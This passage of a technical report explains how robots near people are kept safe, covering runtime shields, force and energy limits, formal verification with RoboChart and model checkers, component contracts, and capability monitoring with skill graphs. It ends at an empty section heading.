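The safety argument works by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. It carries out a new piece of movement only after the shield has confirmed that a safe stop can follow, so it always has a checked braking movement available. The argument holds even if the proposed movements aren't sensible, so the shield can work with any planner, including a language model.

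The benefit comes from using current values. At 0.3 m/s, the counter arm can stop in 0.06 s, and the separation formula gives only about 0.5 m. If the arm is also moving away from the person, the sets may not overlap even at a shorter distance.

In step 4, the energy limit depends on whether the arm could trap the body part. The shield can rule out trapping if the person's hand cannot reach the worktop in the time available, if the gap between arm and worktop is wider than the hand, or if the arm is moving away from the worktop. It can then use the higher limit for free contact. This matters most for sharp tools, because earlier experiments found that serious skin injuries from free contact occur at 5 to 20 times the impact speed that causes them when the body part is trapped.

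To measure how much work a robot could do under the shield, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary robot. They then simulated how a moving robot would have responded under different safety methods. With SARA shield, the robot completed 92.6% of the movement it would have completed with no safety system. The figure was 59.2% with an earlier monitor that used reachable sets to prevent all contact, and 6.8% with a fixed zone that stopped the robot whenever someone came within 1.17 m of its base. With SARA shield but without its check for trapping, the figure was 82.3%.

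The people in these recordings had no moving robot to react to, so the team repeated the comparison with a real arm. The results were similar, at 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the earlier monitor. The team also drove the arm into a force sensor, using four tool shapes and the settings for five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit.

A second collision test, for contact in which the body part is free to move, provides weaker evidence. The arm struck a pendulum, and the team calculated the energy from how high the pendulum swung. All the results were below the limits, but this method measures only the energy the pendulum received, which may be less than the arm had. At higher speeds the pendulum received much less than the limit, and the team suggested that the collisions may have been less elastic than they had assumed.

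The guarantee also depends on demanding assumptions. A motion-tracking system measured each person's position, and few kitchens have one. The shield needs a map of every surface against which the arm could trap someone, so an open drawer that isn't on the map could invalidate the check. The shield accounts for people moving at up to 1.6 m/s, but its energy limits assume that they don't actively move into a painful contact. Someone who turns around quickly and walks into the arm could be hit harder than the calculation allows.

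In a 2026 review of the field, Zanella and colleagues found that most industrial set-ups still don't adjust their limits to the person's position. They attribute this partly to immature sensing technology and partly to smaller companies' preference for simpler and cheaper systems. These companies set one limit for the worst case and accept that the robot will run slowly.

### Errors in the estimate of the robot's mass

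The rule that a robot's mass is M/2 plus its payload is easy to use, but it gives the same answer for every pose. In reality, an arm's effective mass depends on the direction of the collision. If someone pushes sideways on the end of an outstretched arm, the joints turn and the arm feels light. If they push along its length, the joints can hardly give way and it feels much heavier. Zanella and colleagues give a more accurate formula:

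m = 1 / (uᵀ J(q) B(q)⁻¹ J(q)ᵀ u),

where u is the direction of contact, q is the set of joint angles, B(q) describes how the arm's mass resists turning at each joint, and J(q) converts joint speeds into the speed of the point of contact.

They used this formula to calculate speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda arm in poses throughout its workspace. For a brief contact with a free hand, the average limit was 2.21 m/s, and the M/2 rule allowed 90% of that speed. For the chest, the average was 1.55 m/s, and the rule allowed only 57%. The rule lowers the hand limit less because the hand's own small mass dominates the reduced mass. If the counter arm's true mass in some direction were 4 kg instead of 10 kg, its limit for the hand would rise only from 1.36 to 1.42 m/s, while its limit for the chest would rise from 0.63 to 0.93 m/s.

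Missing information about the person lowers the speed limit far more than the error in the robot's mass does. If the controller can't identify which body part the arm might hit, it has to use the limit for the face, which is 0.15 m/s for the Panda under the M/2 rule. That is 7% of the average limit for a hand and 10% of the limit for the chest. If it also has to allow for the arm trapping someone, the limit falls to 0.10 m/s. A good person detector can therefore let a robot move many times faster, which gives companies a strong reason to rely on one before anyone knows how often it fails.

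The M/2 rule can also set the speed limit too high. If the counter arm's true mass in some pose were 15 kg, the correct limit for the chest would be 0.54 m/s, and an arm moving at 0.63 m/s would exceed the permitted force. A rule that is conservative on average does not protect a person whom the arm hits in that pose. The standard's requirement to measure contact forces helps, but only if the installer tests the worst poses.

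Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, limit energy directly, so they don't need an accurate model of the arm's mass. They give the controller a fixed budget of energy, and every push that speeds up the robot uses some of it. When the budget runs out, the controller can't accelerate the arm any further. They tested this only in simulation.

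Benzi and colleagues also object that the standard's speed limits are too low because it assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues disagree, and their argument seems right. The force peaks when the flesh is most compressed, before any bounce, so bouncing can't change the peak. They add that limiting the robot's whole kinetic energy to what the flesh can store amounts to assuming that the person is always trapped. For the counter arm and a free hand, that would reduce the speed limit from 1.36 to about 0.32 m/s. The extra caution may be welcome on a worktop, but such a low limit weakens the claim that energy limits let robots move faster.

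Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi instead use the motors to make the arm respond to contact as if it were lighter. In their simulations, this allowed higher speeds under the same force limits. However, the arm stays within those limits at the higher speeds only if the controller responds correctly during the collision, a condition that doesn't apply to a physically lighter arm. If the controller fails, the arm hits the person with its real mass at a speed chosen for a lighter one.

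### Sharp tools and hot loads

The force limits are valid only for blunt contact. Most arms have rounded covers, but the gripper may be holding a knife, a skewer or a broken glass. Even a Class I robot could then cause injury. Its maximum force of 50 N is below the 65 N limit for the face, but if it pushed a skewer with a one-square-millimetre tip that hard, the pressure would be 5,000 N/cm², about twenty times the limit that Svarny and colleagues used for the chest.

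SARA shield has separate energy limits for different tool shapes. When a tool traps a hand, the limit is 0.49 J for a blunt tool and 0.02 J for an edge. The counter arm, with its effective mass of 10 kg, reaches 0.02 J at only 0.06 m/s. The limits for sharp shapes come from experiments on dewclaws instead of human skin, so they are less certain than the limits for blunt contact. They also don't cover a knife that keeps pushing after it has stopped accelerating, so the robot needs a separate limit on sustained force.

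These limits protect people only if the controller has information about what the gripper is holding. The list of skills doesn't provide this, because "pick" is the same skill for a spoon and a knife. The arm could use a camera to recognise knives, but then the speed limit would depend on a trained network. A simpler rule is to treat everything in the gripper as sharp unless the arm took it from a compartment that holds only blunt objects. This would make the arm slow, but an engineer could check the rule without testing the camera.

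The danger from a hot load can extend beyond the arm. The speed formula doesn't include temperature, and ISO 10218-2 refers to a separate standard for hot surfaces. An arm carrying a pan of boiling water could therefore scald someone while staying within every force limit.

Stopping can even cause the accident. From 1.5 m/s, the counter arm brakes at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration due to gravity. During steady braking, the surface of the water would settle at an angle θ given by

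tan θ = 5 / 9.81,

or about 27 degrees, and at first it could slosh higher than that. A full pan would spill, probably in the direction of the person for whom the arm is stopping. The assessor could add the distance that the water might travel to S_p, or lower the arm's speed whenever it carries liquid so that it can brake gently. At 0.3 m/s, it could take the full 0.3 s to stop, and the surface would tilt by only about 6 degrees. For a full pan, the gentler stop is safer, even though the arm takes five times as long to stop as it would with maximum braking from that speed.

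### Robots that fall when they stop

Both methods treat a stationary robot as safe. That is reasonable for an arm fixed to a worktop, since brakes can lock its joints when the power fails. Part 1 of ISO 10218 requires the robot to hold its manipulator in a safe position in such cases. A two-legged robot, however, stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting its power makes it fall.

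A rough calculation shows how serious the fall can be. Take a humanoid that is 1.7 m tall and weighs 60 kg, and suppose that its joints lock and it topples like a uniform rod. Its centre of mass drops by 0.85 m, which releases

60 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 500 J.

The top of the robot's head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 m/s. Only part of the 500 J would go into a person underneath, but even one per cent, 5 J, would exceed the roughly 1.6 J that the flesh of the chest stores at the 280 N force limit. If the joints went slack instead of locking, the robot would fold up and land closer to its feet, but with most of the same energy.

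The separation formula gives an impractically large distance for such a robot. The rod takes about 1.2 s to fall from a lean of 5 degrees. Assuming the counter arm's reaction time, a person could walk 2.1 m towards the robot before it landed, and the robot could reach 1.7 m from its feet. Adding the counter arm's sensor terms gives a separation of about 4 m, which is more than most kitchens have room for.

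The argument behind the runtime monitor also fails for a robot that can fall. Thumm and colleagues define the safe state for an arm as a complete stop, and every check ends with a movement that reaches it. For a humanoid, the braking movement would have to end in a posture that needs no power, such as kneeling or sitting. If sitting down took 2 s, the monitor would have to predict where people could be for that whole time, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m. The robot would also need working motors, a charged battery and correct balancing software until it was down, so the emergency stop button could not simply cut the power.

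This weakens the main attraction of physical limits, which is that they don't depend on software. A humanoid's balancing software becomes part of the safety function and would need to be as reliable as the brakes of an ordinary robot arm. Developers can reduce the damage from a fall by making the robot shorter and lighter, since the energy of the fall is proportional to both height and mass. But a robot 1 m tall that weighs 15 kg would still release about 74 J. If the robot doesn't have to climb stairs, a wide and heavy wheeled base is the better solution, because it keeps the robot upright without power and so lets it stop safely when the power is cut.

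## Proving that a model of the robot meets its requirements

The separation distance of 1.23 m protects people only if the counter arm's software triggers the stop in time. Testing may miss a fault in that software, because some faults appear only when events happen in a particular order, and an engineer could walk up to the arm a few hundred times without producing it. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that applies mathematical proof to software, would instead describe the robot in a language with an exact meaning and prove that every possible run meets the requirement.

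### A robot reduced to events and operations

RoboChart, a diagram language from the University of York, supports proofs that a model of a robot meets its requirements. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (Ye, Foster and Woodcock, 2023) explains that a RoboChart model replaces the physical robot with a "robotic platform", a list of variables, events and operations. Variables hold values that the software can read, events are signals between the software and the body, and operations are things the software can make the body do. The software consists of controllers, which contain state machines and can affect the body only through the platform.

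The main example is a small vehicle that searches for dangerous gas. Its platform has events for gas readings, obstacles and distance travelled, and operations such as move and randomWalk. One controller analyses the gas and the other drives. If the gas is concentrated enough, the vehicle drops a flag and stays where it is. The model does not cover how well the wheels grip or how the gas sensor works.

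A state machine moves between named states by transitions. Each transition can have a trigger (the event that sets it off), a guard (a condition that must hold) and an action. RoboTool, the software for drawing these diagrams, translates them into CSP, a mathematical notation for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. This translation gives each diagram one exact meaning.

A miniature model of the counter arm needs only one event, personDetected, and two operations, move(v) and stop(). Suppose its state machine has three states:

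- In Moving, the software calls move(v). If personDetected occurs, it calls stop() and goes to Stopped. If it receives a request to pour, it goes to Pouring.
- In Pouring, it tilts the jug and then rights it, which takes about a second, before returning to Moving. The programmer made it ignore events until then, because a sudden stop would spill the water.
- In Stopped, it waits until someone restarts the arm.

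The requirement is that stop() must follow personDetected within 0.1 s.

### How a model checker finds a late stop

A model checker is a program that explores every run of a model. Suppose the model's clock ticks every 0.01 s. The checker starts from the initial state and lists everything that could happen next, such as a tick, a request to pour or personDetected. It works out the state that each of these leads to, then repeats the process from each new state until it finds no more.

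For the counter arm, the checker has to record the machine's current state, the speed, and how long a detection has gone unanswered. Three machine states, three possible speeds and twelve values for the time (no unanswered detection, or 0 to 10 ticks since one) give at most 108 combinations. Every run that meets the deadline stays within these combinations, however long it lasts, so a finite search can cover infinitely many runs.

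In this model the search finds a violation, and the checker prints the events that led to it, which is called a counterexample:

1. The arm is in Moving and receives a request to pour.
2. The machine enters Pouring.
3. personDetected occurs.
4. The clock ticks eleven times, and the software has not called stop().

Testing the arm only while it puts plates away would never reveal this fault. The engineer could fix it by letting Pouring respond to personDetected, and then rerun the checker. If the new search finishes without finding a violation, the requirement holds for every run of the model.

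FDR, the model checker that RoboTool uses for CSP, treats the problem as a comparison between two sets of traces. A trace is a list of events in the order in which they happen, and the model passes if

traces(model) ⊆ traces(requirement).

The requirement allows any events until personDetected, and after that forbids only an eleventh tick before stop(). A model in which time halts after personDetected would therefore pass, because it would never reach the eleventh tick. To close this loophole, *Model Checking and Verification of Synchronisation Properties of Cobot Welding* (Murray, Anisi and colleagues, 2024) pairs each deadline check with a check that time cannot halt.

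The number of combinations grows quickly as a model becomes more detailed. If the counter arm had six joints and the model recorded each angle to a tenth of a degree, the angles alone would give 3,600⁶ combinations, or about 2 × 10²¹. Ye and colleagues cite a capacity of roughly 10²⁰ states, assuming the states compress well, for a version of FDR that runs on a computer cluster.

In theorem proving, an engineer uses a proof assistant to derive a property from the model's rules, much as in algebra, without visiting the states one by one. But this can require a simpler model. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on the route planner of an inspection rover, where a model checker could not handle grids larger than 4 × 4. Theorem proving covered grids of any size, but only for a simplified version of the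 planner.

### Requirement templates and four robots

Writing requirements in CSP takes training that most robot engineers don't have. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) presents nine sentence templates that software can turn into formal statements. For the counter arm, the engineer would fill in the deadline template to get "If ever personDetected occurs, then at some point, but within 10 rounds, stop shall be true", where a round is one tick. Other templates cover the order of events, probabilities and freedom from deadlock, in which the software can do nothing further. The results go into a safety case, the structured argument that a robot is acceptably safe.

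The method uses three tools to check a model. FDR checks the order and timing of events, PRISM calculates probabilities and averages, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks for deadlock in models that FDR can't handle. Yan and colleagues tried the method on four robots.

| Robot | Tool | Requirements checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mail delivery robot | PRISM | The chance of running out of power at each of eight offices is below 0.5; the robot makes more than 8 moves on average before running out; at least one run avoids getting stuck |
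| High-voltage controller of a painting robot | FDR | The voltage follows its setting; two control signals go to zero when the power supply is off; the normal operating state is reachable |
| Safety monitor of an underwater vehicle | Isabelle | The monitor cannot deadlock |
| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | FDR | The software answers requests for camera images; the planner can reach its planning state, cannot deadlock and cannot get caught in an endless internal loop |

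They report no failed checks. The mail robot's diagram has only 8 states and 11 transitions, but different positions and battery levels bring the total to 643,972 states. PRISM needed 40 to 44 seconds for each of the eight offices on a 1.6 GHz processor. The underwater monitor has real-valued parameters, which FDR can't handle, but Isabelle's automatic tools found a proof.

These results are exact, but several of the requirements are weak. A mail robot that was certain to run out of power away from its charger would still pass if it were equally likely to do so at each of the eight offices, because the chance at each office would be 0.125. A robot that almost always gets stuck would meet the requirement that at least one run avoids getting stuck. None of the unscrewing robot's four requirements limits the force of its screwdriver.

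The painting robot's requirements have a less obvious weakness. High voltage can cause sparks that ignite the paint, so the voltage setting has to go to zero when the power supply fails. But FDR compared traces without a deadline, and this only rules out other events happening before the setting goes to zero. Software that froze at the moment of the power failure, with the setting still high, would also pass. A deadline would rule this out if the engineer also checked that time can always advance in the model. However, none of the four case studies uses the deadline template, which the counter arm needs.

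The templates save a specialist little time at first. An engineer spends 5 to 10 minutes putting each requirement into a template, and the software then generates each set of formal statements in under a second. By hand, writing the formal statement takes 3 to 10 minutes and adding the result to the safety case takes another 1 to 2. The templates help most when the robot's model changes, because the engineer can repeat all the checks without rewriting them. If a check fails, the summary report identifies the requirement, but the engineer has to open the underlying tool to find the counterexample.

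### Contracts between components

A model of a whole robot is often too large to check at once, so engineers divide the proof by component. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component must do, provided that the other components meet their own contracts. Luckcuck and colleagues write such contracts for robots that run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), where the software consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages.

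For the counter arm, contracts could divide up the reaction time of 0.1 s, which has to include detection:

| Component | Assumption | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person detector | The lights are on and the person is in view | Sends personDetected within 0.06 s |
| Controller | personDetected arrives | Calls stop() within 0.03 s |
| Brake driver | The controller calls stop() | Starts braking within 0.01 s |

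Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the three assumptions and G₁, G₂ and G₃ the promises. Each contract states that A implies G. If G₁ also implies A₂, and G₂ implies A₃, then

A₁ ⇒ G₁ ⇒ A₂ ⇒ G₂ ⇒ A₃ ⇒ G₃.

So if the lights are on and the person is in view, the arm starts braking within 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.1 s. Engineers can verify each component separately, and if they replace the detector, they only have to check that the new one satisfies the same contract.

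The contracts also show that the requirement in the miniature model was too loose, because it allowed the controller the full 0.1 s after personDetected. With the detector and brake driver as above, braking might then not start for 0.17 s. In the extra 0.07 s, the person and the arm would move (1.6 + 1.5) × 0.07, or about 0.22 m, closer together, so the required separation would increase by that much. A proof of the original requirement would be correct, but the 1.23 m separation would be too short.

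Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. For example, the detector's contract might guarantee that it locates people as long as the arm doesn't block its camera, while the controller's contract guarantees that the arm stays out of the camera's view as long as the detector supplies people's positions. This reasoning is valid if each guarantee depends only on guarantees that held at earlier ticks, and all of them hold at the start. The proof then works by induction, like the one for SARA shield.

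Luckcuck and colleagues apply their method to a rover that inspects a nuclear storage facility. They first simplify the network of nodes by hand, dropping some and merging others. They then write a contract for each remaining node, derive properties of the whole system, and verify each node by a suitable method. For example, proof may work for a planner, but a machine-learning component will probably need testing. Their tool, VANDA, also turns the contracts into runtime monitors that can detect violations.

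This flexibility makes the method practical, but the conclusion is no more reliable than the weakest promise it depends on. If tests showed that the counter arm's detector misses one person in a thousand, the chain of promises would fail for that person, even if the proof for the controller were perfect.

### Late and missed detections

The welding study by Murray and colleagues shows how much a proof can depend on an assumption about hardware. Their system used a UR10e arm and a turntable that had to move in step, but it welded poorly around corners. They built a RoboChart model of the existing software that chose the movement commands. To keep the search small, they modelled only two of the arm's six joints and limited distances to −1, 0 and 1.

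All seven checks passed under the assumption that the machines always kept to schedule, and none took more than 16 seconds. Six of the seven failed when the time left for a movement could be negative, meaning that the machine should already have arrived. In one counterexample, the turntable's state machine received a movement request with negative time left, reported that it was out of sync and shut down, although it was required to keep running.

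They concluded that the real machines were not keeping to schedule, recalibrated the system and got much better welds. This is good evidence that model checking can help find a fault. But the failed checks concerned lateness, and recalibration aligned the equipment with its computer model, so the better welds are weaker evidence for their diagnosis.

A missed detection is worse for the counter arm than a late one. If the detector misses someone, personDetected never occurs. The requirement applies only after personDetected, so the software meets it without doing anything, as it would if the camera were unplugged.

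An engineer could add missed detections to the model and use PRISM to calculate how often they would matter. But as Ye and Woodcock (2024), in *RoboCertProb*, point out, PRISM assumes a closed world, with no inputs from outside the model. They provide a way to specify such inputs, but the engineer still has to supply the numbers. Suppose people approach the counter arm ten times a day and the detector misses one approach in a thousand, independently of the others. The chance of at least one miss in a year is

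1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 97%.

If the detector missed one approach in a million, the chance would be about 0.4%. The calculation is exact for either miss rate, but only trials can show which rate is right.

The program also has to behave like the model. RoboTool can generate C++ code from a state machine, which reduces the risk of a mismatch. Murray and colleagues instead had to reconstruct a model from an existing program, so their proof also depends on how accurately the model matches that program.

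### Neural networks as unpredictable components

The most serious objection to this approach is that a large neural network has no state machine with a few named states. Engineers can verify some small networks. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) lists tools that do this for controllers whose input is a short list of numbers, such as position and velocity. Starting from a set of possible states, the tools use the network and the physics of the robot to compute which states could come next, one step at a time.

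A camera makes the proof much harder. Even a small colour image of 640 × 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and the proof has to cover how the scene produces them. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* proposes replacing the camera with a trained model that generates an image from the robot's state. The proof then covers only the generated images, and a real kitchen may have glare or steam that those images don't show.

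Supporters of formal proof can reasonably reply that nobody needs to prove anything about the network. Engineers can treat it as an unpredictable component and prove that the software around it works whatever the network does, just as SARA shield works with any planner. In the counter arm's model, the language model would be free to call any of the five skills at any time. There are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences of ten calls, but the checker only has to consider five calls from each state. A proof that stop() always follows personDetected in time then holds for any language model, but it doesn't establish that the arm will pour into the right mug.

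The reply works only if the surrounding software is itself proved correct. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and found that formal methods give strong guarantees only where the stated criteria, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about its motion fit the task. One of its examples is a safety filter by So and colleagues that overrides unsafe commands. The filter's theorem applies to an exact mathematical function, but the experiments approximated that function with a neural network and omitted the extra check that would extend the guarantee to the network.

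Proof can also constrain individual actions. *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model uses Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, to define all the valid actions for a task. Separate software then searches for an action that fits the definition and checks it before the robot moves. The system represents uncertain quantities as intervals, and a fully certified action has to be valid for every value in them.

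For example, one of their conditions for a two-finger grip is

2μN ≥ mg,

where μ is the friction coefficient, N is the force of each finger, m is the object's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 2 kg load for the counter arm weighs 19.6 N. If μ is known to be 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 19.6 N. If μ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the check requires 32.7 N, even though a lighter grip might work.

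On a real arm, the system completed 13 of 15 runs, compared with 5 of 15 for GPT-6 Astra controlling the arm directly. On RoboDojo, it carried out only actions that Lean had certified and succeeded in 73.8% of episodes. Episodes in which no action passed the check count as failures, but certified actions can fail too. Fan and colleagues state that their proofs cover "the stated models and checked points, not the physical world". For instance, the mug may not be at the position estimated from the camera image, or the arm may not follow its commands accurately.

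LEAP also has the language model write the definition that the software uses to check the model's actions, which would be risky in a safety system. If the model leaves out a condition about keeping hot water away from people, an action that scalds someone could pass every check. For the counter arm, an engineer would have to write the safety conditions separately and prevent the language model from changing them.

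## Comparing present abilities with permitted conditions

The contract for the counter arm's person detector applies only while the lights are on and the person is in view. A proof can assume both, but in a kitchen bulbs fail and lenses get greasy. Automated-vehicle engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig argue that a specification fixed at the factory is therefore not enough. They want the machine to keep measuring how well it can do each thing its task requires, and to stop using any behaviour it can no longer perform well enough. To do this, it needs a description of its permitted conditions and an up-to-date estimate of its abilities.

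### The operational design domain

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The usual definition for vehicles comes from SAE, the engineering association behind the levels of driving automation. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) quotes this definition, in which an ODD includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

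A working list of conditions is longer. In *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs*, Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues (2021) took the elements of German motorways and city streets from construction guidelines and traffic law and sorted them with a five-layer model. The table adds an example and a possible check for each layer.

| Layer | Example | How a car might check it |
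| --- | --- | --- |
| Road | Lanes and their markings | Map, camera |
| Traffic infrastructure | Signs and traffic lights | Map, camera |
| Temporary changes to either | Road works | Notices of planned works, camera |
| Objects | Vehicles, pedestrians and their movements | Camera, laser rangefinder |
| Environment | Heavy rain | Rain sensor, weather reports |

Some of these limits are easy to enforce. A car with a map and an accurate position can stay off every freeway. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). But the map may not show a lane that a road crew closed with cones an hour ago, so the car has to detect such closures with its sensors.

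The counter arm's ODD is a home kitchen with the lights on, an adult at home and loads of up to 2 kg. The arm could measure the light with its camera and estimate the load from its motor torques. It has no obvious way to check whether an adult is at home.

Nolte and colleagues describe an ODD as an attempt to turn an open world, where almost anything can happen, into a closed one with stated assumptions. A smaller ODD reduces the risk, but the assumptions can still be false, so the machine has to estimate how close it is to the limits of its ODD.

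They also consider duplicating every sensor, computer and motor so that no single failure affects the vehicle's performance. Such a vehicle would have less need to measure its own abilities, though it would still have to check whether it was inside its ODD. They think full duplication is unlikely in practice because of its cost and the physical limits of sensors. In a dark kitchen, for example, a second camera of the same type would detect as little as the first.

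### Skill graphs and ability graphs

Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, distinguish two diagrams. Engineers draw the first, a skill graph, during design to break a behaviour down into the activities it depends on, and they attach requirements to those activities. A skill here is any activity the system must carry out to reach its goals, so the term covers detecting a person as well as callable actions such as the counter arm's "pick".

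The ability graph describes the finished machine in use. It has the same structure, but adds a measured performance level for each activity. An ability is how well the machine performs an activity at a given moment, which depends on its internal state and the situation. In both graphs, arrows run from each activity to the ones it depends on and never form a loop.

One example is an unmanned vehicle that protects road workers on German motorways. It follows another vehicle along the hard shoulder at up to 10 km/h. A hazard analysis produced 59 hazardous scenarios and 17 safety goals. One of the worst hazards was that the vehicle might swerve into traffic. Limiting its leftward steering to 3 degrees would make it drift across more slowly, so other drivers could react more easily. But it could still drift, so another safety goal was to keep a safe distance from the lane marking.

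The skill graph expresses that goal in numbers. The skill "follow hard shoulder" requires the vehicle to stay at least 0.28 m from the left marking. A skill below it in the graph, controlling the vehicle's sideways motion, may overshoot by at most 0.28 m. The planned path must therefore lie at least 0.56 m from the marking, plus an allowance for error in locating it. During operation, the ability graph compares the vehicle's actual deviation with the 0.28 m limit and tracks how uncertain the marking's estimated position is. An assessor can trace each check back to the hazard of entering traffic.

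This vehicle moves so slowly, and in such a restricted area, that stopping is a safe response in every situation its designers planned for. Most robots lack this advantage; a car in the middle lane of a motorway, for example, cannot always stop safely.

Other authors use the two words differently. Nolte and colleagues were correcting a 2015 paper from their own group, which had swapped the terms because of a translation error from German. *How to Drive* (Pfab, Gehrke and Diermeyer, 2024) uses "ability graph" for the design diagram and "skill graph" for the one that monitors the vehicle. In their 2020 paper, Nolte and colleagues use "capability" for both, but Jatzkowski and colleagues, from the same group, still wrote of skill graphs a year later. Readers therefore have to check whether a graph contains requirements or measurements.

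### A smeared camera on the counter arm

A small graph for "hand over a cup" on the counter arm needs four nodes below the behaviour itself: detect person, estimate hand position, hold cup and brake. Each node has a level between 0 and 1. For detecting a person, the level could compare the specified position error of 0.1 m with the current error:

level = min(1, 0.1 m / current error).

The arm can't directly measure its error in locating people, because it has no other record of where they are. But an engineer could stick a printed marker on a cupboard and store the marker's exact position. The arm could then measure its error in locating the marker and use that as an estimate of its error in locating people.

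Suppose someone touches the lens with a buttery finger and the error grows to 0.25 m. The level for detecting a person falls to 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4. This also limits every activity that depends on detecting a person, because no activity can have a higher level than the worst activity it depends on.

| Node | Depends on | Level, clean lens | Level, smeared lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect person | Camera | 1.0 | 0.4 |
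| Estimate hand position | Detect person | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Hold cup | Gripper | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Brake | Brakes, joint encoders | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hand over a cup | Estimate hand position, hold cup, brake | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If the threshold is 0.5, the monitor removes "hand over" from the skills that the language model may call. The levels for holding and braking haven't changed, so an arm that is already holding out a cup can stop without dropping it. When someone wipes the lens and the marker test gives a small error again, the language model can call the skill again.

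Picking up and putting down plates doesn't require knowing where anyone's hand is. The arm could continue those tasks, rather than shut down completely, if the controller increased the protective separation distance from 1.23 m to about 1.38 m to cover the larger position error.

Nolte and colleagues' 2020 paper expresses this as an overlap between two sets of actions:

A_adm = A_env ∩ A_int,

where A_env contains the actions that the surroundings allow, A_int contains those that the machine's present abilities allow, and A_adm contains those it may take. The smeared lens rules out handing over. It also rules out pouring, since a hand might be next to the cup. A_int is then {pick, place, open drawer}. If someone is leaning against the drawer, A_env excludes opening it, and the arm may only pick and place.

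The same fault can matter a lot for one task and hardly at all for another. In the paper's example, a car that is blind to the rear can still drive straight across a junction with little difficulty, but a car without enough rear sensor coverage should not change lanes. The paper also warns that decisions at this level can take seconds, so a critical fault may need a separate, much faster fallback, such as the counter arm's low-level controller.

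### Automatic graphs and a monitoring prototype

A real vehicle needs many such graphs, and people make mistakes when they draw them by hand. Jatzkowski and colleagues automated part of the work. Experts first draw a base graph for each behaviour, showing the skills that behaviour needs on any road. A knowledge base links each element of the ODD to the skills it requires. A user then selects a behaviour and the ODD elements present, and the software adds the missing skills and their dependencies.

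For lane keeping, for example, the base graph includes estimating the vehicle's position in the lane and controlling its steering. If the user adds solid and dashed lane markings, the software adds a skill for perceiving each type and a more general skill for perceiving lane markings. If the ODD changes, the user can regenerate all the graphs instead of finding every place that needs correcting.

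Experts reviewed the generated graphs and found no missing skills or dependencies. Comparing them with hand-drawn graphs revealed inconsistencies, missing dependencies and, rarely, missing skills in the hand-drawn ones. The paper gives no count of these errors, so it shows that the software can catch mistakes but not how many it prevents. The generated graphs were too detailed for monitoring, with a separate skill for perceiving each type of traffic sign.

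Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems*, built a monitor that calculates the levels. It uses a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities at each node depend on the nodes that feed into it. Each node has four possible states: good, probably good, probably bad and bad. Experts wrote if-then rules for every combination of inputs, and the software turned the rules into probabilities. It then combines the four probabilities into one score:

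b = 0.5 + (P(good) + 0.33 P(probably good) − 0.33 P(probably bad) − P(bad)) / 2.

The team ran the monitor on data recorded from a real research vehicle and altered the data to simulate faults. In the scenario, the car drives along a straight one-way street at 50 km/h and can either keep to that speed or stop. After 2 seconds, one or two of its four electric motors fail. At 3.8 seconds, its position estimate becomes much noisier, as might happen when buildings block the satellite signal.

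| Simulated faults | Score for accelerating | Lowest score for controlling speed while driving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One motor fails | 63% | 54% |
| One motor fails, then the position estimate degrades | 63% | 34% |
| Two motors fail, then the position estimate degrades | 37% | 27% |

Schubert and colleagues suggest giving up any manoeuvre that scores below 50%. Under that rule, the car could drive on after losing one motor, but once the position estimate degraded as well, it could only stop. The scores for stopping stayed much higher because the experts' rules heavily weighted the ability to slow down, which the motor failures barely affected.

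The experiment shows that a monitor can report a fault to higher levels of the system and rule out one manoeuvre while keeping another. It is weaker evidence that the car could have stopped, because the team assumed that the hydraulic brakes and all the computers worked perfectly and that the monitor detected each motor failure immediately.

The scores of 63% and 37% also mostly restate the experts' labels and aren't estimates of how often a car with two or three working motors would cope. The experts rated the drive system "probably good" with three working motors and "probably bad" with two. A node rated "probably good" with certainty scores 0.5 + 0.33/2, or about 67%, and one rated "probably bad" with certainty scores about 34%.

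A node with three inputs needs 4³ = 64 rules, and the rules in the experiment were valid only for that one street. Schubert and colleagues accept that writing rules for many scenarios would be impractical, and that a car on sale shouldn't depend on experts' intuition. They want to replace the rules with relationships derived from quantitative analysis.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

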